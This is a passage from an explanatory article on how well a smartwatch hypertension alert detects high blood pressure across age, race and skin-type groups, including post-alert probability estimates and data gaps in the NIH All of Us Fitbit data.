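| Under 60 / 60 or over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
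| Women / men | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) |
| Non-Black / Black | 1.20 (0.93–1.54) | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) |
| Non-Asian / Asian | 1.42 (0.86–2.35) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Types I–IV / types V–VI | 1.11 (0.84–1.47) | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) |

The watch missed a larger share of hypertension cases in people under 60 than in older people, although the younger group made up 77% of the labelled training set. Under-representation would predict the opposite. Apple suggests that older people may have more advanced disease or changes in their blood vessels, which would make hypertension easier to detect in the pulse wave. Recruiting more young people might not help if their pulse waves contain fewer signs of hypertension.

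The company concludes that sex, race and skin tone made no clinically meaningful difference, but the data are less conclusive. If the watch detects 41% of hypertension in people with lighter skin, the interval for skin type is compatible with 28% to 49% in people with dark skin. More than 100,000 people provided data for developing the algorithm, but the analysis included only 227 people with dark skin. If hypertension was as common among them as in the whole cohort, only about 70 had it, and sensitivity on dark skin was measured in those people alone.

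Because the adjustment includes race, it also removes some of the differences between skin types that overlap with differences between races. This helps isolate the effect of pigment, but a Black user with dark skin wants to know how well the watch works for people like them, whatever the cause.

Similar caution applies to Asian participants, whose results Apple describes as "on par" with other people's after adjustment. Adjusted sensitivity was 42% higher in non-Asian people, but the interval was too wide to show either a difference or equality. The only significant difference in sensitivity by race or ethnicity was that it was higher in Hispanic people. This could be due to chance, since Apple made several comparisons.

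False alerts also accumulate over time. In a separate two-year study with six 30-day periods, 86.4% of 187 people without hypertension never received an alert. If each period had been an independent test with 92.3% specificity, only 62% would have avoided one. The actual share was higher, apparently because the same people tend to trigger the alert repeatedly.

### Estimates for the American population

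A research letter published in *JAMA* in February 2026 estimated what these figures would mean for American adults without diagnosed hypertension. Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania led the analysis with colleagues including Adam Bress of the University of Utah. They applied the sensitivity and specificity from Apple's own trial to a national health survey, without testing the watch again. They estimated that about 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension would get no alert, a figure that comes from Apple's trial.

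*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that an alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35 and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.64. For someone with a 45% chance of hypertension beforehand, the odds are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. An alert raises them to 0.82 × 5.35 = 4.4, a probability of 81%. The table shows results from University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* (2026).

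| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |

The watch would miss about 265 cases of hypertension per 1,000 people aged 60 or over, compared with 82 per 1,000 people under 30. A third of the older people who received no alert would have hypertension. According to University of Utah Health, the researchers worry that not getting an alert could discourage people from having their blood pressure checked with a cuff.

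The differences between groups in the table come entirely from prevalence, because the calculation uses the same accuracy for everyone, but Apple's trial found that accuracy varied with age. Sensitivity and specificity of roughly 50% and 87% in people aged 60 or over, and 35% and 94% in younger people, would be consistent with Apple's ratios. With those values, someone who received an alert would have a 76% chance of hypertension if aged 60 or over and a 49% chance if under 30. The gap is narrower than in the table, but prevalence still affects the result much more than the measured differences in accuracy.

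These figures describe the 2025 version. Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, expected a software update to improve the feature. The FDA clearance allows Apple to retrain the algorithm and add demographic information as an input if tests show the new version is non-inferior to the original.

### All of Us and the effect of free devices

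All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, aims to collect health data from a diverse group of more than a million Americans. In 2019 it began to let participants share data from a Fitbit they already owned. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* reports that more than 15,000 had done so by 2023, about 1.5% of the programme's target of a million. Because participants have to own a Fitbit and choose to connect it, the group that shares watch data can be much less diverse than the programme as a whole.

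Weighting the data could correct some imbalances in age or race, but it cannot make up for people missing from the data. The programme has tried to reach them through its WEAR study, which lets researchers choose whom to invite and gives eligible participants a free Fitbit Charge 4 or Versa 3. The data available to researchers in 2023 came from the earlier bring-your-own-device project, so researchers could not use them to measure how much free devices had changed the mix of participants.

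Giving participants a free watch also doesn't prevent gaps in the data. People forget to put it back on after charging, wear it too loosely or take it off when they are ill. If illness makes people take the watch off, the data will lack the hours needed for screening.

In 2023, the All of Us programme's data also contained no record of skin colour, tattoos under the sensor or which Fitbit model each person wore. Researchers could compare heart-rate data by race but could not tell whether a difference came from pigment, the device or something else. The programme already takes standardised physical measurements, so it could add an instrument reading of skin colour at the wrist.
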